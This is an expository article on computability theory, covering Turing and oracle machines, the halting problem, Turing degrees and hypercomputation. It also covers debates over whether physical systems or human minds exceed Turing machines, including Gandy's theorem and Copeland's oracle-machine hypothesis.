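# Oracle machines, hypercomputation and the claim that human minds exceed Turing machines

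## Turing machines, oracle machines and degrees of unsolvability

Computability theory is the branch of mathematical logic that studies which problems a step-by-step procedure can solve, given all the time and paper it needs. The standard model of such a procedure is the Turing machine, an idealised computer that the English mathematician Alan Turing described in 1936. Turing showed in the same paper that no Turing machine can solve certain precisely stated problems. Two years later, in his doctoral thesis, he imagined an oracle machine, which is a Turing machine that can also look up, in a single step, values of a function that no Turing machine can compute. Hypercomputation is any process, real or imagined, that computes what no Turing machine can.

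Nobody has built a hypercomputer, and the idea matters outside logic mainly because of a dispute about the human mind. On one widely held view, a Turing machine with the right program could in principle reproduce everything a brain does. Some philosophers think the mind might instead have the same computational power as some kind of oracle machine. The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose's argument, if it works, seems to show that human mathematical understanding exceeds oracle machines as well as Turing machines. Stating these positions exactly requires a little formal theory.

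### Turing machines

A Turing machine has a tape divided into squares and a head that sits over one square at a time. Each square holds one symbol from a finite alphabet; 0 and 1 are enough, with 0 doubling as the blank. The tape is unlimited, but only a finite part of it is in use at any moment. The machine is always in one of finitely many internal states, and its program is a finite list of instructions. Ord's survey *Hypercomputation* gives each instruction four parts: the symbol under the head, the symbol to write in its place, the direction to move, and the state to enter next. When no instruction fits the current state and symbol, the machine halts, and the contents of the tape are its output. A machine that never halts has no output.

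Ord's first worked example is a machine that decides whether a number is even. The number n is written on the tape as a row of n 1s, and the machine should leave a 1 if n is even and a 0 if it is odd. It needs only two states for the counting, one meaning "even so far" and the other "odd so far". The machine switches state at every square as the head moves along the row, and its state when the head reaches the first blank determines the output.

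A function is Turing-computable when a single Turing machine can produce all its values, each in finitely many steps. Ord notes that adding tapes or heads, or letting the machine choose among several next moves, does not change the class of computable functions. Alonzo Church's lambda calculus and Stephen Kleene's recursive functions, two very different-looking definitions from the same years, also pick out this class. This agreement is much of why logicians accept the Church–Turing thesis, the claim that a Turing machine can calculate whatever a person can calculate by following rules with pencil and paper. The thesis covers only this kind of human calculation, not what physical systems in general can do.

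A program is a finite text, so a whole number can encode it, and a machine can take the number of another machine's program as its input. Turing used this to design a universal machine, which reads any program together with an input and runs the program on that input.

### The halting problem

Programs are finite texts, so they can be arranged in a numbered list. The functions from whole numbers to whole numbers cannot. Given any list of such functions, one can define a function whose value at 1 differs from the first function's value at 1, whose value at 2 differs from the second function's value at 2, and so on. This new function differs from every function on the list, so the list is incomplete. There are therefore more functions than programs, and most functions are not computable. This "diagonal" argument does not show whether any function that people care about is uncomputable.

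Turing's example was the halting problem, which programmers would care about. The task is to determine, for every program and every input, whether the program eventually stops on that input. Some programs obviously stop, some obviously loop, and many others can be settled with ingenuity, but no single machine can settle every case. Ord's version of the proof assumes that such a machine exists and derives a contradiction.

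1. Suppose a machine H solves the halting problem. Given any program p and input y, H itself always stops, with output 1 if p halts on y and output 0 if it does not.
2. Build a new machine D around H. Given a program p, D uses H to find out whether p halts when its input is p's own number. If H's output is 1, D goes into an endless loop. If H's output is 0, D halts.
3. D is a Turing machine, so it has a program, with a number d. Start D on the input d.
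4. If D halts on d, then H's output for that pair is 1, and in that case D loops. If D does not halt on d, then H's output is 0, and in that case D halts.

D therefore halts if and only if it does not halt, which is a contradiction. Since D can be built from H by routine steps, the assumption that H exists must be false.

Half of the problem is still solvable. We can confirm that a program halts by running it until it stops, but if it runs for ever, waiting will never show us that. Logicians call such a problem semi-computable, meaning that a machine can confirm every "yes" but may run for ever on a "no". Running a program for a finite time can refute the statement that it runs for ever, but can never establish it. Such a statement is a never-halts sentence (logicians write "Π1 sentence"), and much of the argument about minds and machines concerns how people come to know that these sentences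 are true.

Ord illustrates how close a machine can come to solving the halting problem. The machine gives every pair of program and input its own square on a tape, with each square starting at 0. It runs all the pairs in rotation, a few steps each, and changes a square to 1 when its pair halts. Each square changes at most once and ends up with the right digit, but the machine has no way to mark a 0 as final. A device that may revise its answers can therefore be right about the halting problem in the long run, but it can never certify that it has finished revising.

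### Why a single question is always computable

Any single question with a yes-or-no answer is computable, including whether a famous open conjecture is true. One short program prints "yes" and stops, and another prints "no" and stops. One of the two is correct, so a Turing machine that gives the right answer exists, even if nobody knows which one it is.

The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about the distribution of the prime numbers, is a good illustration because its status has just changed. *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) recounts that the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof on 20 November 2026, found with Anthropic's AI system Claude, and that it had passed the checks of the proof-checking system Lean by the next day. Mathematicians learned the answer from the proof, but the computability of the answer did not change, because the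 program that prints "true" already had the right output before the announcement.

The same is true of any finite set of questions. Some Turing machine has a table in its program of the billion digits that record whether each of the first billion programs halts on a blank tape. Finding the table may be hopeless, but the definition of computability does not require anyone to find it. Only an infinite family of questions can be uncomputable, and it is uncomputable when no single finite program answers them all. A claim that minds exceed Turing machines therefore has to concern an open-ended ability, because a Turing machine can be built to output any particular theorem that somebody has proved.

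### Oracle machines

Turing's *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals*, a 1938 Princeton thesis published in 1939, studies sequences of ever stronger systems of logic. The oracle machine takes up barely two pages, and Turing used it to show that a certain class of problems lies outside another class. He had defined a "number-theoretic" theorem as one of the form "θ(x) equals zero for infinitely many natural numbers x", where θ is a function of a simple computable kind. He then showed that this form is equivalent to "for every x there is a y such that φ(x, y) equals zero". To convert the first form to the second, φ(x, y) is defined as θ(y) + 1 when y is not greater than x, and as θ(y) otherwise. Then φ(x, y) is zero only when y is a zero of θ greater than x, and such a y exists for every x exactly when θ has infinitely many zeros. Turing's examples of problems that can be put in this form included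 Fermat's last theorem and the Riemann hypothesis.

He next supposed "some unspecified means of solving number-theoretic problems", which he compared to an oracle. He said of its nature only that "it cannot be a machine". A machine with access to this oracle follows a table of instructions like any other, except in one special state, which he labelled o. When the machine enters o, a marked sequence of symbols on its tape spells out a formula that codes a number-theoretic statement. The machine then passes into one of two other states, depending on whether the statement is true, and resumes following its table.

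The philosopher Jack Copeland restates the design in more general terms in *Turing's O-machines, Searle, Penrose and the Brain*. In his version, the oracle can supply the values of any function with values 0 and 1 that no Turing machine computes. The machine writes its query on the tape between two marker symbols and enters the call state. It then goes into the 1-state or the 0-state, whichever matches the function's value for that query. The oracle gives its answer only through this state and writes nothing on the tape. A machine can have several oracles, each with its own call state. Textbooks usually drop the condition that the function be uncomputable, which does no harm, because a subroutine could do the same work as an oracle for a computable function.

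Apart from its calls to the oracle, an oracle machine works like a Turing machine, following a finite program and operating on discrete symbols one step at a time. The oracle amounts to an infinite table of values, but any run that halts makes only finitely many calls and so uses only a finite part of the table. As Copeland points out, Turing did not explain how an oracle might work physically, nor had he explained in the 1936 paper how to build an ordinary Turing machine. In both papers he used the machines to mark out classes of problems.

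The most commonly discussed oracle is the halting oracle, which answers every instance of the halting problem for ordinary Turing machines. It can also be used to answer many other questions about programs. To find out whether a program p, started on a blank tape, will ever print the number 7, we can write a second program that runs p and halts if and only if p prints a 7, then ask the oracle whether the second program halts. To find out whether p halts on at least one input, we can write a program that runs p on all inputs in rotation and halts when any of these runs halts. Again, one query is enough.

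These are cases of relative computability. A function g is computable relative to a function f when some oracle machine with f as its oracle computes g. The machine can compute g because it is given the values of f, much as anyone who can add can learn to multiply. This doesn't establish whether either function is computable without an oracle.

### The same proof, one level up

Some problems remain undecidable even for machines with a halting oracle, including the halting problem for those machines. The oracle answers halting questions only about programs that do not call it, and a program that does call it may also halt or run forever.

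The earlier proof carries over almost word for word to machines with an oracle. Let f be any oracle, and suppose that a machine H with oracle f decides, for every program that uses f, whether it halts. As before, we build a machine D around H that loops when H outputs 1 and halts when H outputs 0. D is also a machine with oracle f, so it has a program number d, and on input d it halts exactly if it does not. This is a contradiction, so H cannot exist. The proof still works because programs that use an oracle are still finite texts, and one machine's program can still be used as part of another's.

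Turing himself gave a version of this argument, adapted to his 1936 machines, which print digits forever instead of stopping with an answer. Suppose an oracle machine could identify all the oracle machines that print digits forever. Another oracle machine could then go through these in order, work out the nth digit of the nth machine for each n, and print the opposite digit. This machine also prints forever, so it is on the list, say at place K. Its Kth digit would then have to be the opposite of itself. Turing concluded that the problem of identifying these machines is not number-theoretic. He had introduced oracle machines to show that such a problem exists.

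The Turing jump takes an oracle A to the halting problem for machines that have A as their oracle, which is usually written A′ and read "A jump". A′ is always strictly harder than A. An oracle for A′ can answer any question about A. To learn whether A has the value 1 at n, one can write a program that queries A at n, halts on a 1 and loops forever on a 0, and then ask A′ whether the program halts. By the proof just given, an oracle for A cannot answer every question about A′.

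Logicians classify problems by Turing degree. Two problems have the same degree when each is computable relative to the other, so all the problems in a degree are equally hard. All computable problems share the lowest degree, 0. The halting problem for Turing machines has degree 0′, the halting problem for machines with a halting oracle has degree 0″, and the sequence continues with 0‴ and so on. In Copeland's terminology, a first-order oracle machine has the halting oracle, a second-order machine has an oracle for the halting of first-order machines, and so on.

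The ladder continues past the finite rungs. A single oracle can combine the answers from all of them by taking a rung number along with each question, and machines that use this oracle still cannot solve their own halting problem. One can continue in this way through a long series of infinite stages, for as long as there is a systematic notation for them. No oracle anywhere on the ladder makes every function computable. By the counting argument, the programs that use any one oracle can be put in a list, but there are too many functions to fit in any list.

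### Statements and the rungs that settle them

The sequence of jumps matches the arithmetical hierarchy, which classifies statements by their logical form. The hierarchy starts with properties of numbers that a machine can check in finite time, such as being prime. It ranks statements by how many times "for every number" and "there is a number" alternate in front of such a property.

Goldbach's conjecture has a single "for every" and states that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Checking any one even number takes finitely many steps, since only smaller primes can add up to it. A program can therefore test 4, 6, 8 and so on, and halt at the first failure. The conjecture is true exactly if this program never halts, so one query to a halting oracle would settle it.

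The twin prime conjecture states that there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 17 and 19 or 41 and 43. Equivalently, for every n there is a prime p greater than n such that p + 2 is also prime. A direct search cannot settle the conjecture. Finding more pairs does not prove it, and a long stretch without pairs does not refute it, because another pair may turn up later. A halting oracle can determine whether there is a pair beyond any particular n, because such a pair exists exactly if a program that searches for one halts. Consider an oracle program that queries the halting oracle about n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and halts at the first "no". The twin prime conjecture is true exactly if this program never halts. The next oracle up, of degree 0″, can determine this with one query, because it decides whether machines with a halting oracle halt.

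| Degree | What an oracle of this degree answers | Form of statement that one query settles | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Anything a Turing machine can compute | A finite check | 41 and 43 are both prime |
| 0′ | Whether ordinary programs halt | "For every n" or "there is an n" | Goldbach's conjecture |
| 0″ | Whether programs with a halting oracle halt | "For every x there is a y", or "there is an x such that for every y" | The twin prime conjecture |
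| 0‴ | Whether programs with an oracle of degree 0″ halt | Three alternating quantifiers | Some fixed gap between primes recurs for ever |

Each jump adds one alternation because of what it takes for the oracle's answers to be correct. A program with a halting oracle halts exactly when it has a finite halting run in which every oracle answer is correct. A finite run is enough to confirm the answer "this halts", but the answer "this never halts" is a claim about every number of steps. The statement that the program halts therefore has the form "there is a run such that, for every number of steps, …", which has one more alternation than the statement that an ordinary program halts.

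In this notation, Turing's 1939 oracle is at 0″, one level above the halting oracle, because it answered questions of the form "for every x there is a y". Turing saw that the two kinds of question differ. He showed how to turn "is this computable function zero everywhere?" into a number-theoretic problem, and remarked that the converse is not quite true.

Both example conjectures still appear to be open, although AI systems came closer to proving each of them in September 2026. OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra proved a weaker relative of Goldbach's conjecture, according to the Chinese news report *GPT-6 Astra取得哥德巴赫猜想重大突破* (凤凰网, 2026): every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two numbers that each have an odd number of prime factors, counting repeats. This is weaker because such numbers include not only all the primes but also others, such as 8 and 12. Progress on the twin prime conjecture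 is measured by the smallest number N for which infinitely many pairs of primes are proven to differ by at most N, and the conjecture requires N to be 2. According to *张益唐孪生素数猜想，被GPT-6破新纪录* (凤凰网, 2026), Yitang Zhang proved a bound of 70 million in 2013, which was later lowered to 246, and GPT-6 reached 186 in September 2026 after two other improvements in the same week.

The hierarchy in the table measures what it takes to answer every question of a given form by one method, not how hard a single statement is to prove. Zhang's theorem, that some gap between primes recurs forever, has three alternating quantifiers and was proved in 2013, while Goldbach's conjecture has one and has been open since 1742. The truth value of any single statement is trivially computable, as before. A statement can also have a simpler equivalent. Turing put the Riemann hypothesis in "for every, there is" form, and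 logicians later found an equivalent statement that a particular program never halts. Whole families of questions cannot always be simplified in this way. A machine with a halting oracle can decide whether a program halts on at least one input, but no machine with that oracle can decide, for all programs, whether each halts on every input.

### Degrees between the rungs

There are degrees strictly between 0 and 0′. In 1944 the American logician Emil Post asked whether every semi-computable problem is either computable or as hard as the halting problem. Albert Muchnik in the Soviet Union and Richard Friedberg in the United States showed independently, in 1956 and 1957, that some are neither. An oracle for a problem at one of these intermediate degrees does something that no Turing machine can do, but, as Copeland explains, a machine with only that oracle cannot do everything a first-order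 oracle machine does.

Their method builds two sets of numbers, A and B, side by side, so that neither is computable relative to the other. There are infinitely many conditions to meet, because every program must fail to compute A with oracle B and fail to compute B with oracle A. To make program e with oracle B fail to compute A, the construction picks a fresh number x, leaves it out of A for the moment, and runs the program on x using B as it stands so far. If the program never outputs "x is not in A", x stays out of A and the program has failed. If it does output that, the construction puts x into A, which makes the output wrong, and freezes the finite part of B that the run consulted, so that the output cannot change.

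Freezing part of B for one condition can block another condition that requires adding a number there. Friedberg and Muchnik ranked the conditions so that a higher-ranked one can override a freeze made by a lower-ranked one, which then has to start again with a new number. Each condition has only finitely many above it, and each of those acts only finitely often, so every condition is eventually left undisturbed and succeeds.

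Neither A nor B can be computable, since a computable set is computable relative to any set. Neither can be as hard as the halting problem. Both sets are semi-computable, because the construction adds numbers and never removes them, and a halting oracle decides every semi-computable set. If A were as hard as the halting problem, then B would be computable relative to A, and it is not. Because A and B are incomparable, the degrees are not linearly ordered. Mathematicians constructed these sets to meet the conditions, and nothing like them has come up in ordinary mathematics, where the semi-computable problems classified so far are either computable or equivalent to halting. The sets still matter for the question about minds, because they show that a mind, or any physical process, could exceed every Turing machine without being able to solve the halting problem.

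### Hypercomputation

Hypercomputation is any process that yields the values of a function that no Turing machine can compute. The standard theoretical example is an oracle machine with a halting oracle. Ord compares ten designs and sorts them by the resource that gives each its extra power, such as uncomputable information from outside, an infinitely long program, or infinitely many steps. The accelerating machine uses infinitely many steps. It takes one minute for its first step, half a minute for the second, a quarter for the third, and so on, so it completes infinitely many steps within two minutes. It can solve the halting problem by running any given program and raising a flag if the program halts. If the flag is still down after two minutes, the program never halts.

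Speed alone does not let a machine compute more functions, because Turing's definition sets no limit on time or memory. The standard quantum computer is the case people most often mistake for an exception. For some problems it has methods far faster than any known for ordinary computers, but a Turing machine can eventually solve every problem it can. The state of n quantum bits is a list of 2ⁿ numbers, and each operation changes the list by a fixed rule of arithmetic. A Turing machine can store the list, to whatever accuracy the answer needs, and update it step by step. For fifty quantum bits the list has about a thousand trillion entries, which makes this hopeless in practice but does not affect computability.

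Randomness is an awkward case under the definition. If a fair coin is tossed forever, the sequence of heads and tails will, with probability 1, be one that no Turing machine can produce, because Turing machines can produce only countably many sequences. In a weak sense, the coin has output something uncomputable. But it does not compute a function chosen in advance, and a second run gives a different sequence. Coin tosses also do not let a machine solve fixed problems that an ordinary Turing machine cannot. If a coin-tossing machine answers each yes-or-no question in a family correctly with probability at least two thirds, an ordinary Turing machine can go through the possible tosses, add up the probability of each answer until one total exceeds one half, and output that answer.

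## The view that no physical system, brains included, exceeds a Turing machine

One widely held view is that minds cannot exceed Turing machines because no physical system can. Brains obey the same laws as other matter. Physicists use ordinary computers to work out what those laws imply, and nobody has found a process whose behaviour a computer could not in principle reproduce. This argument rests on a claim about physics that people often confuse with the Church–Turing thesis.

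### From clerks to physical systems

In 1936 a "computer" was a clerk who did calculations, and the Church–Turing thesis concerns only what such a clerk can work out by rote. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997, revised 2023), the clerk's method consists of finitely many exact instructions, reaches its result in finitely many steps and requires no insight or ingenuity. Turing argued from the clerk's limitations. A clerk can take in only so many symbols at a glance, changes one at a time and has finitely many states of mind. Neither the thesis nor Turing's argument is about molecules or neurons, or about a mathematician searching for a proof, who is not working by rote.

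The agreement between Turing's, Church's and Kleene's definitions does not extend the Church–Turing thesis to machines in general. In 1980 Allen Newell, a pioneer of artificial intelligence, took this agreement as evidence about the limits of all machines. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry treats his inference as a fallacy, because the agreement bears only on what people can calculate by rote. For similar reasons, the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini denies in *Computationalism, the Church–Turing Thesis, and the Church–Turing Fallacy* (2007) that the thesis supports a computational theory of mind.

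Claims about physics proper became prominent in 1985, when the physicist Stephen Wolfram proposed that a universal computer can simulate any physical system. David Deutsch, who laid the foundations of quantum computing, independently proposed that some universal machine "operating by finite means" can perfectly simulate every finite physical system. Deutsch recognized that a Turing machine cannot meet this standard. In classical physics a particle's position can be any real number, so the possible states form a continuum, while a Turing machine works with discrete symbols. The universal machine he proposed was a quantum computer.

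Later versions ask only for simulation to any specified degree of accuracy, so a Turing machine can again qualify as the simulator. This is a mild concession; we call π computable because one Turing machine can supply as many digits as anybody requests, even though none ever finishes writing it out.

### Modest, bold and super-bold versions

These claims differ in strength. Piccinini (*The Physical Church–Turing Thesis*, 2011) separated "modest" versions, about physical systems that compute, from "bold" ones, about all physical systems. Copeland, Shagrir and Sprevak (*Zuse's Thesis, Gandy's Thesis, and Penrose's Thesis*, 2018) added a "super-bold" version, which also covers questions about a system's whole future, such as whether the solar system is stable.

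| Version | Claim | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Modest | Every function that a physical computing system computes is Turing-computable | A device that computes the answer to every halting question |
| Bold | A Turing machine can simulate any physical system to any required accuracy | A process whose state after a given time no Turing machine can approximate |
| Super-bold | A Turing machine can work out every aspect of any physical system's behaviour | A physical system with an undecidable question about its long-run behaviour |

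The super-bold thesis implies the bold one, which implies the modest one. A counterexample to the modest thesis would therefore bring down all three.

The bold thesis is the one that matters for the argument about minds. If it is true, a Turing machine can reproduce a brain's behaviour, including every line a mathematician writes. The modest thesis applies to the brain only if the brain is a computing system, so someone could accept it and still hold that neurons do something other than computation that no Turing machine can reproduce.

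Piccinini defends the modest thesis, and his account of computing limits the room it leaves for minds that exceed Turing machines. *On Computation* (2013), a critical blog post, quotes his condition that a finite observer can use a physical computation "to obtain the desired values of a function". A mathematician who could correctly tell whether any given program halts would meet this condition whatever her neurons were doing, because other people could ask her questions and use the answers. An uncomputable process in the brain that never affected anybody's answers would be consistent with the modest thesis, but it would not support the claim that human mathematical understanding exceeds Turing machines.

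No Turing machine can predict an endless series of fair coin tosses, so true randomness would refute the bold thesis if a simulation had to reproduce the actual outcomes. Defenders can instead require a simulation to reproduce only the probabilities, or they can let the Turing machine use random coin tosses. As the previous section explained, coin tosses do not help a machine solve fixed problems that it could not otherwise solve.

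### Gandy's theorem

In 1980 the logician Robin Gandy, Turing's only doctoral student, tried to extend Turing's analysis of human clerks to machines. His "Thesis M" was that a Turing machine can compute whatever any machine can calculate. He narrowed this to discrete, deterministic, mechanical devices and offered a proof for them. He needed a new argument because Turing's analysis assumed a clerk who writes one symbol at a time, whereas a machine with many parts can change any number of symbols at once. Wilfried Sieg and John Byrnes explain in *An abstract model for parallel computations* that Gandy based his restrictions on physics, whereas Turing had based his on the limits of human memory.

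Gandy assumed that a device's smallest parts cannot be smaller than some fixed size and that no change spreads faster than light. So only a limited region can influence any given part in a single step, and that region can hold only a limited number of parts.

From this starting point he drew up four principles. The Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway invented in 1970, satisfies all of them. It has a grid of square cells, each on or off, that all update at once. A cell that is on stays on if two or three of its eight neighbours are on, and otherwise goes off. A cell that is off comes on if exactly three neighbours are on.

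1. **Form of description.** The device has a set of possible states and a fixed rule that turns each state into the next. In Life, a state is the pattern on the whole grid, and the rule is one round of updating.
2. **Limited hierarchy.** A state may have parts that themselves have parts, but for each device there is a fixed limit on how deep this nesting goes. A Life grid can be as large as we like, yet a list of pairs of adjacent cells is always enough to describe it.
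3. **Unique reassembly.** The basic parts come in a limited number of types, and they fit together into the whole state in only one way. In Life the types are pairs such as "on next to off".
4. **Local causation.** The next condition of each part depends only on a bounded neighbourhood. In Life this is the cell itself and the eight cells around it. Gandy considered this the most important of the principles.

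He proved that any function computed by a device of this kind is Turing-computable. This is easy to see for Life, because a Turing machine can store a finite pattern on its tape, inspect the cells one by one with their neighbours, and write the new pattern on a fresh stretch of tape. Each update may take millions of steps, but computability sets no time limit.

The general case is harder because the parts of a device may overlap, many of them may print on the same region of tape, and there may be no upper limit on how many change at once. The Turing machine has to work out all the local changes and then fit the results into a single state, a step that relies on unique reassembly. *A Category Theoretic Interpretation of Gandy's Principles for Mechanisms* (2018) replaces Gandy's way of coding states with abstract conditions on local updating, and again every system that meets the conditions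 is computable.

The theorem removes one reason for thinking that brains exceed Turing machines, which is that billions of neurons work at once. If neurons were discrete parts that affected one another only locally and by fixed rules, having billions of them would make the brain faster but would not let it compute anything a Turing machine cannot.

Neurons may not meet Gandy's conditions, and he excluded two large classes of system from his theorem. The first is Newtonian machines, which may contain rigid rods of any length and messengers that travel at any speed. A single step can then depend on parts at any distance, so local causation fails. This exclusion matters little for brains, because real signals do not travel faster than light. The second exclusion matters more. It covers "essentially analogue" devices, which work with continuously varying quantities. Standard physics describes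 the voltage across a neuron's membrane as varying continuously, so the theorem does not cover the brain unless voltages matter only to limited accuracy.

Gandy returned to analogue machines in a 1993 manuscript, which Copeland and Shagrir quote at length in *Physical Computation* (2007). Suppose someone proposes an analogue machine to determine which of the first J programs halt. Anyone who knows an upper limit on the running times of those that halt does not need the machine. They can run all J programs up to that limit and conclude that any program still running will never halt. Gandy claimed that, under standard physical laws, nobody can design an analogue machine that decides all J cases correctly unless they already know such a limit. He presented this as a challenge to designers and doubted that anyone could prove it without severely restricting the notion of an analogue machine. Copeland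 and Shagrir regard the question as open.

They also found gaps in the discrete case. In one example, two ordinary machines share a tape, one printing only 1s and the other only 0s. If the pauses between their steps follow an uncomputable pattern, the digits on the tape can encode the solution to the halting problem, with a 1, then a 0 if the first program halts, then another 1, then a 0 if the second program halts, and so on. Gandy's principles do not account for such timing. But the example depends on an imaginary universe whose laws include the uncomputable pattern, and there is no sign that pauses in our universe behave this way. A proposed relativistic computer, described in a later section, falls outside the principles for a different reason and stays closer to known physics. Copeland and colleagues conclude that Gandy's thesis is an empirical hypothesis, although Gandy had hoped to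 establish it from very general assumptions.

### How much information a brain can hold

A separate argument applies to analogue and discrete systems alike. A continuous quantity could in principle hold infinitely many digits, and those digits might encode an uncomputable function. Modern physics suggests that no brain has room for them. In 1981 the physicist Jacob Bekenstein used the thermodynamics of black holes to derive a limit on how much information a region can contain. If a system with total energy E fits inside a sphere of radius R, the number of bits I satisfies

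I ≤ 2πRE / (ħc ln 2)

where ħ is the reduced Planck constant and c is the speed of light.

A 1.5-kilogram brain has roughly the density of water, so as a ball it would have a radius of about 7 centimetres. Its energy, by E = mc², is about 1.35 × 10¹⁷ joules. With ħc at 3.16 × 10⁻²⁶ joule-metres, the limit comes to about 2.7 × 10⁴² bits. This limit is very generous, because it counts the mass-energy of every atom, nearly all of which plays no part in thinking. But it is still finite, and it allows the brain at most 2 to the power of 2.7 × 10⁴² states that any measurement could tell apart.

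A device with finitely many states is weaker than a Turing machine, which has unlimited tape. Suppose a device with N states has to read a row of 1s followed by a row of 0s and report whether the rows are equally long. Among N + 1 different lengths for the row of 1s, at least two must leave the device in the same state. It will then respond identically to any row of 0s that follows, so it will give a wrong answer for one of those two lengths. A Turing machine can do the task by going back and forth along its tape and crossing off the symbols in pairs.

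The halting problem is also solvable for such devices. A device with N states that runs by fixed rules and receives no outside input either stops within N steps or returns to an earlier state, after which it repeats itself forever. On this reasoning, a brain is less powerful than a Turing machine.

The obvious objection is that laptops are not Turing machines either. A laptop with 16 gigabytes of working memory can hold only about 1.4 × 10¹¹ bits in it, so it also fails to compare rows correctly once they are long enough. Computer scientists still describe it as a Turing machine because the same program would keep giving correct answers if somebody added more memory. Those who think that minds exceed Turing machines can idealize minds in the same way. Their claim is about what a mathematician's way of reasoning could achieve with unlimited time and paper, and the number of states in an actual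 brain does not settle that.

The objection is fair and defeats the short version of the argument, but it does not show that a brain could match a hypercomputer. If a brain has finitely many states, moves between them by fixed rules and has unlimited paper, the two together form a Turing machine, with the brain as its head and the paper as its tape. Turing remarked in 1948 that a man with paper, pencil and rubber, under strict discipline, "is in effect a universal machine". So the idealisation of unlimited storage, which turns a laptop into a Turing machine, does the same for a finite brain. Anyone arguing that brains exceed Turing machines would have to idealise something else, such as the precision of a voltage or a supply of answers from outside, and then explain why that idealisation is relevant to real brains.

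### Uncomputable behaviour and undecidable questions

Physicists have proved several undecidability results, but most of them are not direct evidence against the bold thesis, because a system can behave computably even when no general method can answer some questions about it.

In Life, for example, a Turing machine can compute any later generation from any finite starting pattern. But some Life patterns behave like universal Turing machines, and for any program, one can lay out a pattern in which a certain cell turns on if and only if the program halts. No Turing machine can therefore determine, for every pattern and every cell, whether the cell ever turns on, since that would solve the halting problem. The question is undecidable because it is about an unlimited future, not because anything uncomputable happens on the grid.

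A physical system with an uncomputable evolution would be much more remarkable, because no Turing machine, given the starting state and a time, could work out the state at that time even approximately. If people could prepare such a system and read off the result, they might be able to use it as an oracle. They can't use the Game of Life this way, because an observer would have to watch the grid for ever to confirm that a cell never comes on.

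The same goes for brains. Even if a Turing machine could simulate a person's brain from moment to moment, there might be no general method for telling whether people like her, if they lived forever, would eventually accept a given statement. The undecidability of such questions would not show that brains do anything a Turing machine cannot.

The best-known undecidability result in physics concerns the spectral gap, the gap between a material's lowest energy level and the next. In 2015 Toby Cubitt, David Perez-Garcia and Michael Wolf encoded the halting problem in descriptions of how neighbouring atoms interact, so no algorithm can decide for every such description whether the material has a gap. Wolpert and Korbel (2025), in *What does it mean for a system to compute?*, list further cases, including whether a quantum system of many particles settles into thermal equilibrium. They leave open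 whether the uncomputability belongs to nature or is an artefact of the mathematical theories.

These results threaten the super-bold thesis, but Copeland and Shagrir point out in *The Church-Turing Thesis: Logical Limit or Breachable Barrier?* (2019) that the bold thesis may still hold, since a Turing machine may be able to simulate each of the processes. Even the threat to the super-bold thesis is uncertain, because Cubitt's group called its model highly artificial and did not know whether the result extends to more natural ones. The candidates for a truly uncomputable evolution, such as certain solutions of the wave equation, come from other work, and nobody knows whether the starting conditions they need can occur.

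### Where the physical theses stand

None of the three theses has been established, and no observation counts against any of them. Copeland and Shagrir wrote in a 2019 article that there is "not a shred of evidence" that the super-bold thesis is false in the actual universe, but that it would be premature to call it true. Copeland and colleagues likewise know of no empirical evidence against the bold thesis. The modest thesis is the safest because it claims the least, but its truth also depends on what counts as computing, which philosophers still dispute.

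The lack of counterexamples gives this view some support. Searches since the 1960s have produced imaginary machines and idealised equations but no working device. The philosopher Eli Dresner (2008) finds this puzzling, since Turing's limit began as an account of human clerks and there is no obvious reason why it should apply to the rest of nature. Still, most of the searching has been theoretical. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Remarks on the Physical Church-Turing Thesis*, presents the physical version as a falsifiable claim about the universe, which new physics could refute.

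The logician Martin Davis (1928–2023), who studied under Church, held with few reservations that no physical system, including the brain, exceeds a Turing machine. *Martin Davis* (De Mol, Matiyasevich and colleagues, 2025) describes him as a convinced mechanist about the brain and an outspoken critic of hypercomputation. He argued that its advocates get past Turing's limit only by dropping the finiteness conditions on which Turing's analysis depends, an objection that also arises for machines that use exact real numbers. *Definability as Hypercomputational Effect* quotes his remark that a usable physical version of an uncomputable function would need "a revolutionary new physical theory". Yet when Davis asked whether we can utterly exclude some new development that would give an uncomputable quantity a physical form, he answered, "Of course not."

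## The view that the mind could be an oracle machine

Nobody has proved that every physical system stays within Turing's limit, so a brain might exceed it. In 1998 Copeland argued that philosophers had overlooked the possibility that the brain is a computing machine, but one more powerful than any Turing machine. In 1987 the psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird had listed three positions and held that the only alternative was to treat consciousness as scientifically inexplicable. Copeland kept those three and added the last two below.

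1. The brain is a computer equivalent to some Turing machine.
2. The brain is not a computer, but a Turing machine can simulate it perfectly, as it supposedly can a hurricane or the digestion of a pizza. The philosopher John Searle holds this view.
3. No computing machine can simulate everything the brain does in thinking. Penrose holds a strong version of this view.
4. The brain is an oracle machine.
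5. An oracle machine can simulate the brain perfectly and a Turing machine cannot, but the brain is not itself an oracle machine.

The additions are new only if oracle machines count as computing machines. Anyone who reserves the term "computing machine" for Turing machines will see the additions as varieties of the third position. Copeland counts oracle machines as computing machines because they follow a finite stored program that operates on discrete symbols one step at a time. On his view, someone who doubts that a Turing machine could match the mind can still hold that the mind computes.

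Suppose a structure in a mathematician's brain receives a coded pattern and settles into one of two states, and the state always matches the value of an uncomputable function for that pattern. The rest of her brain works like an ordinary computer and sometimes uses this structure. She would then be an oracle machine, whether or not she knew it.

Copeland does not claim that brains work this way. A chart in Copeland and Sylvan's *Beyond the Universal Turing Machine* places "certain biological systems" among the machines beyond Turing's limit, but with a question mark.

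### An oracle as a physical part

The hypothesis is a form of mechanism, the view that the mind is the working of a physical system whose parts obey regular laws. The definition of an oracle machine specifies the function whose values the oracle returns but not what the oracle is made of, just as the definition of a Turing machine doesn't specify what moves the tape. The oracle could be a classical process or a quantum one, and later sections examine the candidates. Someone can therefore accept the hypothesis without believing in a soul or holding any particular view about quantum physics.

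Copeland calls this broader outlook "wide mechanism". Piccinini points out that it also allows for brains that compute nothing. He notes that much of the most rigorous work in theoretical neuroscience describes neural mechanisms without giving computation any explanatory role. Evidence that the brain is not a Turing-equivalent computer would therefore not show that it is an oracle machine.

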